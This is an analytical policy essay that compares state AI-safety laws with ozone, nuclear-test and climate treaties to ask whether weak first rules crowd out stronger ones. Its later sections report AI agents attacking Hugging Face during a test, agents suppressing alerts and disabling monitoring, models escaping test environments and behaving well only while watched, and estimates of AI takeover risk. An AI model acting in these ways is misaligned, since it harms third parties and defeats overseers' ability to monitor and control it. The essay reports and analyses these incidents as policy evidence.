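The three laws look like a deliberate sequence, and Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks they probably are one, with California supplying transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois audits. CSIS confirms that important state legislators coordinated their work. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the free-market think tank AEI, calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. AEI's support is welcome and unexpected, but its reasoning is also a reason to be wary of the stricter rules that might follow.

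SB 53 took effect in January 2026, after New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act and less than five months before the Illinois legislature voted. By then it can't have revealed much about AI risk, built up an experienced agency, or created a large audit industry, but other states could draw on its text. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois closely followed California's and New York's definitions, thresholds and structure, and Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, also describes the Illinois bill as modelled on those states' laws.

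States can act faster by copying laws before anyone knows how they work, but a weak law can then spread as easily as a good one. *AI Policy Contagion*, by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, criticises the spread of a California rule on labelling AI-generated content to New York, Florida and Virginia, even though California's governor had asked legislators to fix the rule before it took effect.

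The idea of audits also predates SB 53. SB 1047 had included them in 2024, and Bommasani and colleagues reported in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law, that Illinois and New York legislators were already considering bills with yearly audits. The Illinois law therefore took its contested part, the audits, from SB 1047, the stricter bill that failed, and the rest from SB 53, the lighter bill that passed. Shortly after SB 1047 was vetoed, Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* also proposed the bill's whistleblower rules as a starting point for later policy.

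Illinois is still the best evidence that SB 53 enabled something stronger, because its legislature considered audits before and after the California law. Its 2025 audit bill didn't become law. A year later, SB 315 passed the senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to NBC News figures cited in AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 Requires Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Labs*. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the bill by then. Both companies already had to publish frameworks in California, so the extra cost of complying with the Illinois law was small.

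But a lot else had changed in that year. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because the model could find flaws in software, and CSIS says this significantly increased concern about frontier AI, even within the Trump administration. The Illinois votes came the following month. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face didn't happen until July, so it can't have influenced the votes.

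Federal inaction also played a part. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) described Illinois as one of several states that went ahead despite the president's warning.

The companies may have had another motive. *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published by OpenAI, proposes that Congress adopt the state laws as a national standard and then override the states. A company that expects this has a reason to help write a state law it can accept, whether or not an earlier law has reduced its costs. OpenAI's endorsement may therefore reflect enabling, an attempt to set the terms of a federal ceiling, or both.

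The template has not been enough to get audits required everywhere. Michigan's frontier bill would require them, but CSIS judged in mid-2026 that the bill was far from passing and might lose that requirement. The Massachusetts bill makes audits optional. California has not required them either, although SB 813 and AB 1405 may make a later requirement easier. Trade groups opposing the Illinois bill argued that there were no certified auditors or agreed methods. California's new laws will weaken that objection, and so will a study that Virginia ordered in 2026 on how to license auditors, if legislators act on it.

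SB 53 probably made the Illinois audits more likely by giving legislators a text that one governor had signed and two major developers had come to accept. The effect may have been modest, since the audit proposal already existed and events were moving in its favour. There is much less reason to think SB 53 has made a duty of care or a shutdown requirement more likely in the states, since none of the three laws includes either.

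### Europe's strict law and its delays

The European Union did things in the opposite order. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, put heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and the US government was also pressing the EU to loosen its technology rules. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late.

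In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the duties, and EU legislators accepted a delay in 2026. The duties for systems such as hiring software moved to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. The Commission also proposed to soften a rule already in force that required companies to make sure their staff understood AI. Governments would instead encourage companies to do so.

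The AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI, fared worse. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Opponents had argued that the AI Act and a new law on defective products made it unnecessary. This looks like crowding out, but by a strong law. However, the directive had been in trouble for some time and might have failed even without the AI Act.

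Policy feedback may plausibly explain the delays. For two years the high-risk rules were mainly a future cost to companies, which had time to organise against them. Hardly anyone had benefited from the rules, and the inspectors and testing firms that might have defended them were only beginning to set up. Australia's carbon price had a similar weakness. It began in 2012 and a new government repealed it in 2014, but a public bank that lent to clean-energy projects survived.

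The European case doesn't show that a weaker start would have worked better. If the EU had begun with disclosure alone, the same companies might have blocked anything stronger, and the law is still strict even if it arrives 16 months late. The duties on developers of general-purpose models did begin on schedule in August 2025, but they were less demanding from the outset because the Act left the details to a voluntary code. According to CSIS, the code requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models but lets a developer skip it if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if the developer can't find suitable experts.

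Some stricter American laws were also weakened. In 2024, Colorado passed a duty of care for AI systems that make important decisions about people. Dunne writes that Trump's December 2025 order rolled back or narrowed legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but did not stop the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Lighter laws may survive because opponents have less reason to attack them.

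Even so, SB 53 has provoked a reaction. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes congressional Republicans and AI lobbyists as determined to override state laws as they spread. Illinois's law is particularly vulnerable because its audits don't start until January 2028, a year and a half after the governor signed it. If Congress overrides the law in 2027, auditors won't have earned anything from it and companies won't have learned whether the audits were as burdensome as the trade groups said.

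## Treaties that began weak: ozone, nuclear tests and climate

The American and European AI laws are too recent to show where a weak first step leads over decades, but the treaties on the ozone layer, nuclear tests and climate change are much older. In each case, governments took an easy step while many people wanted a harder one. We can therefore examine what followed, how soon, and what would probably have happened without the easy step.

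### The spray-can ban and the lull after it

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of cheap and stable chemicals, in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners, plastic foam and cleaning fluids. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, break apart and destroy ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and damage crops.

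Spray cans were the largest use of CFCs and the easiest to give up. American shoppers began to avoid them, Oregon banned them, and in 1975 Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences advised that the government could safely wait two years for more evidence. Within a month, according to Resources' *Aerosol Sprays*, federal agencies began announcing plans to phase out CFC sprays anyway.

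The ban on most CFC sprays took effect in October 1978. In a press release, *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), the Environmental Protection Agency predicted that consumers might not notice any difference, because many producers had already switched away from CFCs. CFC releases from sprays had fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977.

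Limiting all the other uses of CFCs was harder. The Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated in 1977 that ending CFC sprays would remove about 60% of American CFC emissions. It expected other agencies to propose rules for the remaining 40% in 1978.

The EPA never issued those rules. In April 1980 it announced that the United States intended to freeze CFC production at 1979 levels, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, and in October it published an early notice of the plan. Nangle (1989), in *Stratospheric Ozone*, writes that the agency never finalised the rule and told Congress in 1983 that it had no immediate plans to regulate CFCs further. The EPA's chronology, *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993), lists nothing between the spray ban of March 1978 and an international treaty in September 1987.

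This looks like crowding out, and Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) give that reading some support in *There's Money in the Air*. They found that public interest and media attention had waned once CFCs disappeared from sprays. Chemical companies had set up a lobbying group to resist the 1980 proposal, but with so little public attention, they had little need for it.

But two other changes at about the same time could each have stopped the EPA's proposed freeze, even without the spray ban. The National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of how much of the ozone layer CFCs would eventually destroy, from about 16% in 1979 to 2–4% by 1983. The Reagan administration, which had little sympathy for wider regulation, took office in January 1981. The EPA had also proposed the freeze two years after the ban, so the easy win evidently hadn't satisfied regulators.

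CFC sprays would probably have kept declining in the United States without the ban, since shoppers and companies had already turned against them. The public would then have lost its most familiar reason to worry about ozone anyway, so the ban may have done little to cause the lull.

### What the 1970s left behind

The stalled proposal later became the basis for a lawsuit. A 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act required the EPA to propose rules for any substance that it judged likely to harm the ozone layer and endanger health. The 1980 notice had called CFC emissions a significant and increasing threat. In November 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency, arguing that the notice amounted to such a judgment and that the EPA therefore had to propose rules.

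The two sides settled, and in May 1986 a judge gave the EPA a timetable for deciding whether to regulate. The order left the agency free to take no action. But *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions* (Colson and Kennedy, 1987), a State Department assessment, concluded that such a decision "would not be sustained" in court, given what officials had already said about the danger. A weak measure that puts a government's concerns on record can therefore help someone force a stronger one years later.

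The spray ban also changed what American companies wanted. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost about 20% of the world market because of the ban, while European companies went on selling CFCs for sprays. Overcapacity then kept American prices flat for more than a decade. American companies had less profit from CFCs to defend, and they had a reason to want their European competitors bound by the same rules.

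### From Vienna to a worldwide phase-out

When governments began negotiating an ozone treaty in the early 1980s, the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on non-essential CFC sprays. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. Each side proposed roughly what it had already done at home, so neither offered to give up much.

Negotiators couldn't agree on controls, and the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, adopted in March 1985, contained none. Its parties promised to cooperate on research and exchange information. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, point out that CFCs appeared only in an annex, as one of many substances that might affect the atmosphere. The Clinton White House's *Environmental Quality* confirms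 that the convention did not alter CFC production or use. But the negotiators passed a resolution that called for further talks on controls, leading to a diplomatic conference.

Two months later, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring. Formal negotiations began in late 1986. The United States sought cuts of up to 95%, while some other governments wanted only a freeze. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a freeze on the main CFCs and then a cut to half of 1986 levels by 1999.

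The parties soon went much further. They agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and industrialised countries agreed in Copenhagen in 1992 to stop by 1996. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, reports in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that the list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to over 90. By 2017 the world had phased out 99% of controlled substances, according to Andersen and colleagues.

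The Vienna Convention didn't crowd out anything, because nobody could have won worldwide controls in March 1985. It probably saved time, since governments already had a forum and a plan for more talks when they learned of the ozone hole over Antarctica. Without the convention, the ozone hole and the EPA's court timetable would still have pushed the United States to seek a treaty, so Vienna may only have brought controls forward by a year or two.

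### Five reasons the ozone rules tightened

Science influenced ozone policy most after the Montreal Protocol was signed. During the negotiations, Benedick writes, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and most scientists considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one". In March 1988, an international panel provided proof that ozone had already thinned over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere and that CFCs had caused the Antarctic hole. Britain had led the opposition to a European phase-out the previous December, but by the spring of 1989 it was pressing the United States to do more.

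Public alarm seems to have played a smaller part than one might expect. Dialogue Earth cites a survey, taken a few months after the Montreal signing, in which fewer than half of Americans expressed serious concern about the ozone layer. The issue ranked behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water.

Companies were close to having substitutes for CFCs but had no reason to finish developing them. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had identified several by the late 1970s, then stopped funding the research because customers wouldn't pay more while CFCs remained available. In 1987 a team of experts estimated that substitutes would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, which sold for about $1.50 a kilogram. Even at five times that price, a kilogram would have cost only about $6 more, a small part of the price of a refrigerator. A guaranteed decline in CFC supplies created a market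 for substitutes, and many users found cheaper alternatives. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards.

Industry changed its position in September 1986, when an alliance of about 500 American producers and users of CFCs accepted international controls. DuPont's motives were partly commercial, since it expected higher margins on substitutes than on CFCs. It also feared strict domestic rules and preferred a weaker treaty that bound everyone. Its support for the Montreal treaty was therefore partly an attempt to prevent stricter rules, which failed because the treaty was easy to tighten and evidence of ozone damage kept growing. In March 1988, within days of the panel's report, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

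The protocol discouraged countries from staying out by restricting trade in CFCs with non-members, so a country that refused to join risked losing suppliers and customers. *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* (Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer, 2025) notes that the parties never implemented these provisions, but a threat can work without being carried out. Every UN member had ratified the protocol by 2009.

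Finally, the protocol made it easy to speed up the timetable. A two-thirds majority that also represented enough of the world's CFC consumption could impose deeper cuts in any chemical already on the list. These "adjustments" bound every party, including those that voted against them, and needed no ratification. Adding a chemical to the list took an amendment, which each country had to ratify. The least willing government could therefore limit the first text, as Underdal's law predicts, but couldn't veto later deadlines. In practice the parties have generally reached consensus, perhaps because a government that others can outvote gains little by holding out.

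### Nuclear tests go underground

Nuclear testing is a better example for people who distrust easy first steps. During the 1950s, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded hundreds of bombs in the open air. Radioactive fallout turned up in milk and children's teeth, and a large protest movement demanded an end to all testing. The three governments began negotiating a complete ban in 1958.

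In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The treaty was fairly easy to accept because each side could detect atmospheric explosions from a distance, without inspectors, and weapons designers already knew how to test underground.

The three countries kept the treaty's limited promise and never tested in the atmosphere again. France and China, which didn't sign, carried out more than 60 atmospheric tests after 1963, the last in 1980. But the three signatories didn't reduce their testing overall. According to the Arms Control Association's yearly counts, they conducted 537 tests in the ten years up to the end of 1963 and 566 in the next ten, though the earlier decade included a pause of almost three years. About two-thirds of all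 their tests, 1,199 out of 1,790, took place from 1964 onwards.

Public pressure fell sharply. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer cited polls in which the share of Americans naming nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1964. The subject soon dropped out of such polls. Boyer thought the treaty had contributed by moving tests out of sight and making the danger seem smaller. But the first poll came four years before the treaty, and many of the same activists soon turned to opposing the Vietnam War. The polls also asked people to choose one problem, so a new worry could displace nuclear war even if people feared it as much as before.

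In a less familiar part of the deal, President Kennedy won over military leaders and doubtful senators by committing the government to a vigorous programme of underground tests. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The deal thus strengthened the laboratories and officials who would later defend underground testing.

Stronger limits came slowly. A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but it didn't enter into force until 1990. Talks under President Carter on a complete ban ended without agreement. In 1991 a group of countries tried to amend the 1963 treaty to cover underground tests, but this needed the consent of all three original parties, and the United States and Britain refused.

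The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, 33 years after the partial ban. It can enter into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In late 2025, nine of the 44 ratifications were still missing, including those of the United States, Russia and China. The five major nuclear powers had nevertheless all stopped announced test explosions by 1996, mostly because the Cold War had ended. Only North Korea announced any between 1999 and 2025.

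### Whether a full ban was available in 1963

Defenders of the partial treaty reply that it couldn't have crowded out a complete ban, because a complete ban was unattainable. Seismographs of the time couldn't reliably distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes, so the United States insisted on inspecting suspicious sites. By early 1963 it wanted seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union had offered two or three and regarded inspection as a cover for spying. Even if the two sides had compromised, two-thirds of the Senate would have had to approve the treaty over the objections of military leaders.

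This explanation is convincing for 1963 but not for the next three decades. Seismology improved, and in the Carter talks the Soviet Union accepted monitoring stations on its territory and, in principle, some inspections. By then the technical obstacle was smaller, but the mass movement that might have overcome the political obstacles had shrunk.

If the nuclear powers had continued testing in the open air, fallout would have kept the issue in the news, and a complete ban in the late 1960s or 1970s might have been somewhat more likely. The partial treaty therefore probably crowded out a complete ban to some extent, though the chance of one was never large. The partial treaty may still have been worth signing, since the alternative was years of additional fallout with no certainty of a better treaty.

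A law that covered only the public release of AI models could have the same weakness. Developers could keep training and using more dangerous models internally, where few outsiders would see the results.

### Climate promises from Rio to Paris

In 1992 governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty modelled partly on the Vienna Convention. It set the goal of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but it put no binding limits on emissions. Industrialised countries only aimed to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. European governments had wanted binding targets, but President George H. W. Bush refused them.

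The binding targets came five years later, in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Industrialised countries agreed to cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012. The weak convention didn't stop governments from agreeing on something much stronger, but the United States, the most important country to include, never joined the stronger treaty. A few months before Kyoto, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that set limits for industrialised countries but none for developing ones. President Clinton never asked the Senate to approve the protocol, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

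The countries that stayed in met their targets, with help from the collapse of Eastern European industry, a recession and purchases of emission credits. Worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose by roughly half between 1990 and 2012.

The 1992 convention may have contributed to Kyoto's troubles. It listed the industrialised countries that would take the lead, and its members agreed in 1995 that only those countries would get new targets. China wasn't on the list and had no target when it became the largest emitter about a decade later. The members also never agreed on a general voting rule, so they make most decisions by consensus. A weak early treaty can therefore fix who has duties and how decisions get made, both of which are hard to change afterwards. But developing countries would probably have demanded the same exemption without the convention, so it is unclear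 how much difference the list made.

Countries tried and failed to agree on how to share out emission cuts at Copenhagen in 2009. The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead let each country set its own target and asked it to set a more ambitious one every five years. The agreement aims to hold warming well under 2°C, and if possible to 1.5°C. The United States has left it twice, in 2020 and in January 2026.

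Benveniste and colleagues calculate that policies since 2010 had cut expected emissions in 2030 by about 10 billion tonnes, from 66 billion. Countries' pledges would cut slightly more, 11 to 14 billion tonnes. Keeping warming to 1.5°C would require cutting another 19 to 22 billion.

### Evidence on aspirational goals

The Paris temperature target is an aspirational goal, which Benveniste and colleagues define as one that is specific, ambitious and not legally binding. To find out whether such goals change what governments do, they reviewed 696 international environmental agreements on 73 issues. They found 93 agreements that had an aspirational goal but no binding target towards the same end. After excluding small, local problems, they had eight issues to study in detail.

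For each issue they asked whether governments made costly changes after adopting the goal and, if so, whether the goal could have been a cause. The answers for the period before Paris were mostly discouraging:

| Issue | Agreement with the goal | Did costly policy changes follow? | Could the goal have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Vienna Convention, 1985 | Yes | Possibly |
| Acid rain in Europe | Air pollution convention, 1979 | Yes | Marginally |
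| Oil pollution from ships | MARPOL, 1973 | Yes | No |
| Sea fisheries | Conventions of 1958 and 1995 | No | – |
| Haze in South-East Asia | ASEAN agreement, 2002 | No | – |
| Desertification | UN convention, 1994 | No | – |
| Plant pests | Convention of 1951, amended 1979 | Very little | – |
| Climate before Paris | Convention of 1992; Copenhagen, 2009 | No | – |

Pollution can fall for reasons other than a treaty. Tanker owners installed expensive equipment to keep oil out of the sea after the United States threatened in 1977 to require it of every tanker that entered an American port. European countries cut the pollution that causes acid rain, but most Western European governments had committed themselves to large cuts before negotiating any binding protocol. Britain acted late and reluctantly. The 1979 agreement may have influenced it, but domestic politics and cheap North Sea gas explain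 much of the change.

Where goals might have helped, they encouraged countries that were already willing or gave campaigners a standard for criticizing their own government. Benveniste and colleagues found little evidence that goals directly persuaded reluctant governments. They advise building domestic support before trying to get a goal into a treaty. By that standard, the plan governments made in Seoul to define thresholds for severe AI risk had poor prospects, because no determined group of countries was ready to defend it.

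The findings are strong evidence that a goal alone is unlikely to achieve much, but weaker evidence about crowding out, because the study tested whether weak goals produced action and did not test whether they prevented something stronger. It also examined goals separately from the forums, deadlines and reporting duties that often come with them. The Vienna Convention's call for further talks, for example, may have done more good than its goal did.

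It is still unclear whether the Paris Agreement led to stricter climate policy. Governments did adopt costly climate policies, and after a 2018 scientific report on 1.5°C, the youth climate movement and many companies adopted that target. But public concern could have produced both the target and the policies. The falling price of solar panels, which owes much to German subsidies, would also have made stricter policy easier without any temperature goal.

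### Conditions that differed

| | Ozone after 1985 | Nuclear tests after 1963 | Climate after 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until governments agreed on binding limits | 2 years | 33 years for a full ban, which was not in force by 2025 | 5 years, but the US never ratified them |
| Substitutes | Producers had already identified several | Computer simulation, from the 1990s | Clean energy, expensive until the 2010s |
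| Who stood to lose | A few companies that could sell the substitutes | Weapons laboratories and armed forces | Fossil-fuel producers, and many countries that relied on them |
| What the public saw next | An ozone hole, then proof of wider losses | Fallout disappearing | Slow warming and steadily stronger evidence |
| What it took to tighten the rules | A two-thirds majority for faster cuts | Consent of all three original parties | Consensus |

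Almost every condition favoured stricter rules in the ozone case, so the table can't show which one mattered most. Of these conditions, negotiators have the most direct control over the rule for tightening. In *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of 147 articles, Kalfagianni and Young (2022) also count the capacity to adapt among the main conditions for a treaty's success. But a majority rule would have done little to strengthen the test ban if the nuclear powers had left the treaty when outvoted.

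Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 against treating the Montreal Protocol as a model for climate policy. Fewer than half a dozen large producers stood to gain from the ozone rules, and the costs were spread thinly among users. Cutting greenhouse gases, by contrast, would impose concentrated costs on powerful industries. Frontier AI also has few producers, and they could sell safer models. But a company that had to stop training more capable models would have no obvious substitute to sell at a higher price. AI rules that reward safer products should therefore be easier to tighten step by step than limits on capability.

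Advocates of modest first steps often cite the Montreal Protocol and their opponents cite the test ban, but both sides chose their case because of how it ended. The eight issues that Benveniste and colleagues studied are a fairer sample because they chose them by how the agreements began. Costly changes followed in only three. However, the sample doesn't include governments that rejected a weak agreement and held out for a strong one, which would be the most important comparison. Weak agreements are also more common where support is weak. In many of the treaties the researchers excluded, governments had enough support to adopt binding targets, so the poor record of agreements that began weak may partly reflect harder problems.

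## Whether the contested measures would do more for safety

The harm from crowding out depends on how much the displaced measure would have achieved. A full phase-out of CFCs was clearly better than a ban on their use in spray cans, because scientists knew which chemicals did the damage. People still disagree, however, about which AI rules would prevent serious harm.

### What disclosure leaves to the company

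A law that only requires publication leaves safety decisions to the developer. A company can publish test results suggesting that its model would help someone build a biological weapon and still release the model. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes SB 53 as providing "disclosure of intentions" and notes that the vetoed SB 1047 would also have prohibited some releases.

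A company can also loosen its framework later, as OpenAI did in 2025. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The review found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models crossed certain danger thresholds. A law that fines companies for breaking their own frameworks may encourage this, because companies can reduce their risk of fines by promising less.

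Safety tests can miss dangers too. Testers look for problems they have already thought of, and a model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California's attorney general has cited OpenAI's own findings on this subject in a lawsuit. OpenAI reported in October that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

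Unreliable tests are also a problem for licensing, because a regulator who relies on them will approve the same dangerous models. A pause or a limit on computing power doesn't require anyone to identify dangerous models, but it also holds back models that would have been safe.

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, roughly estimated how much stronger action could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover at about 45% if only a few people in each company worked on preventing it, with little support from their leaders. The estimate fell to 20% if the leading company gave up much of its lead to work on safety, and to 7% under a strong international agreement to slow down. Greenblatt's later revisions made the difference smaller. These are one researcher's guesses, but about two-thirds of the original improvement came from a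 change in one company's behaviour, which might not require a treaty.

### How weak rules could reduce risk

Even people who want an international ban on superintelligence often support weak rules, because such rules could help in several ways:

- Required tests might catch a serious problem before release, although the most dangerous models may also be the best at hiding what they can do.
- Security rules make it harder for a competitor to catch up by stealing a model, so the leading company is under less pressure to hurry.
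- Reporting duties and whistleblower protection could bring a frightening incident to light while there is still time to respond.
- A standards body or a register of large training runs gives a later, stricter law something to work with, because a government can't limit training that it doesn't know about.

On this view, weak rules are worth having but strong ones are worth far more, because the first two routes are likely to have small effects and the last two depend on someone acting later. Incident reporting also depends on luck, because the first serious incident might leave no one alive to report it.

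Weak and strong measures can also be worth more together than apart. Suppose developers are about to release ten dangerous models. Officials would recognise two of them without reporting or required tests, and six with both. If officials can only ask a company to hold a model back, and companies agree half the time, reporting and tests stop three models. A power to block releases, without reporting or tests, stops two. If officials have that power as well as reporting and tests, they can stop all six models they recognise.

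In this example, the contested power to block does less than the consensus tests if a government can have only one. Once the tests are in place, however, the power to block stops three more models. The order therefore matters, and a weak law that crowded out the power to block would achieve only half of what the two measures could achieve together.

### What California's disclosure law has revealed

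SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so California has the longest record of any American state. Its first big test came in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety evaluation. The law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because it covers only a short list of incidents, such as those that injure or kill someone, and excludes safety evaluations of this kind. At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

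The public has learned nothing from the incident reports that companies file under SB 53. The law exempts the reports from California's public records law, as its text on the legal database Counsel Stack shows. The state's first summary for legislators isn't due until 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

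The published frameworks have been a little more useful. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Outsiders could make the accusation only because the framework was public, but its vagueness made the accusation easy for OpenAI to answer.

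Most public information about the July attack came from Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators whom OpenAI chose to admit. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregularities as early as May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

State investigators learned much more by using older laws. In November California sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company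 had published detailed technical and independent reports.

SB 53 had a poor first year, but that isn't strong evidence against disclosure in general. A wider definition of an incident would have covered the July attack with little burden on anyone. However, legislators had softened the bill under industry pressure, so they may have needed the narrow definition to reach agreement.

Both OpenAI and California now want a stronger law. In August OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced much more demanding recommendations. The state would set minimum standards, require independent testing during training as well as before release, and be able to order an emergency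 shutdown. It could also limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors. These are only proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

The announcement cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments. SB 53 was supposed to supply evidence for later laws, but the evidence behind these proposals came mostly from other sources.

#### Would SB 1047 have prevented the attack?

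Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode made a similar argument to Mission Local, pointing to the bill's audits and its duty to take precautions. Wiener and Calvin both campaigned for SB 1047, but their argument is plausible, because OpenAI carried on after warning signs in May and would have had more reason to stop if it could have been sued for carelessness.

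It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack. A yearly audit might not have fallen between May and July, and the ability to shut a model down helps only if someone decides to use it. Some of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI hadn't yet released, so a rule requiring permission for each release wouldn't have stopped them. To prevent accidents of this kind, a contested measure has to cover how companies use models internally.

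### Resilience instead of restriction

The best-known argument that contested measures might make things worse is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt even very capable technology. They think this will leave time to find problems and adapt, so they favour resilience (a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) over attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

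They argue in part that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, a request for a polite email asking someone to open an attachment may come from a colleague or a fraudster. Email filters and security software can evaluate the message in context, so they may be better places to stop the fraud than the model.

They also argue that restrictions create new weaknesses. If only three companies have a licence to build advanced AI, a flaw in one company's model affects a large share of users, and a thief needs to break into only one of three places. Licensing also protects those companies from competition and gives officials great power over them. A rule that keeps capable models from the public may also keep them from people who would use them to find and fix security flaws.

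Many of the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are consensus measures, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection, transparency and more technical expertise in government. If they are right, a weak law that crowds out licensing could leave people safer.

The July attack gives their view some support. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without outside help, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test. But the intrusion had lasted about two and a half days, and the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face could recover from that. Recovery is much harder after the release of an engineered virus, and may be impossible if AI systems gain enough control to prevent people from shutting them down.

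Resilience also takes time to build, so the argument depends heavily on the pace of change. If attacks become much more capable every few months, a policy of adapting does little for a hospital that needs three years to improve its computer security.

A strict rule may also target the wrong models. Newsom wrote in his veto message that SB 1047 could give people a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. His concern was reasonable for models in general, though the models that attacked Hugging Face came from one of the largest developers.

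How much a contested measure would add depends on the danger:

| Danger | What consensus measures could do | What contested measures could add |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses AI to plan a biological attack | Screening of DNA orders could block a purchase the attacker needs | Licensing could keep the most helpful new models off the market, but not those people have already downloaded |
| AI agents break into other companies' computers | Better security and prompt warnings help victims stop the attack | A duty of care gives developers more reason to contain their agents |
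| A company knowingly releases a dangerous model | A whistleblower or published test might expose it | A power to block stops the release |
| A model escapes control inside the company | Incident reports alert officials, if the law covers internal testing | A shutdown order could stop further use, if the company can still carry it out |
| A model hides a danger that tests don't detect | Very little | A pause or a limit on computing power delays the danger; licensing based on tests doesn't |

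The case for contested measures is strongest where harm would be irreversible and the developer has the most reason to take the risk, and weakest where someone other than the developer can easily stop the harm.

### DNA screening: widely supported and still incomplete

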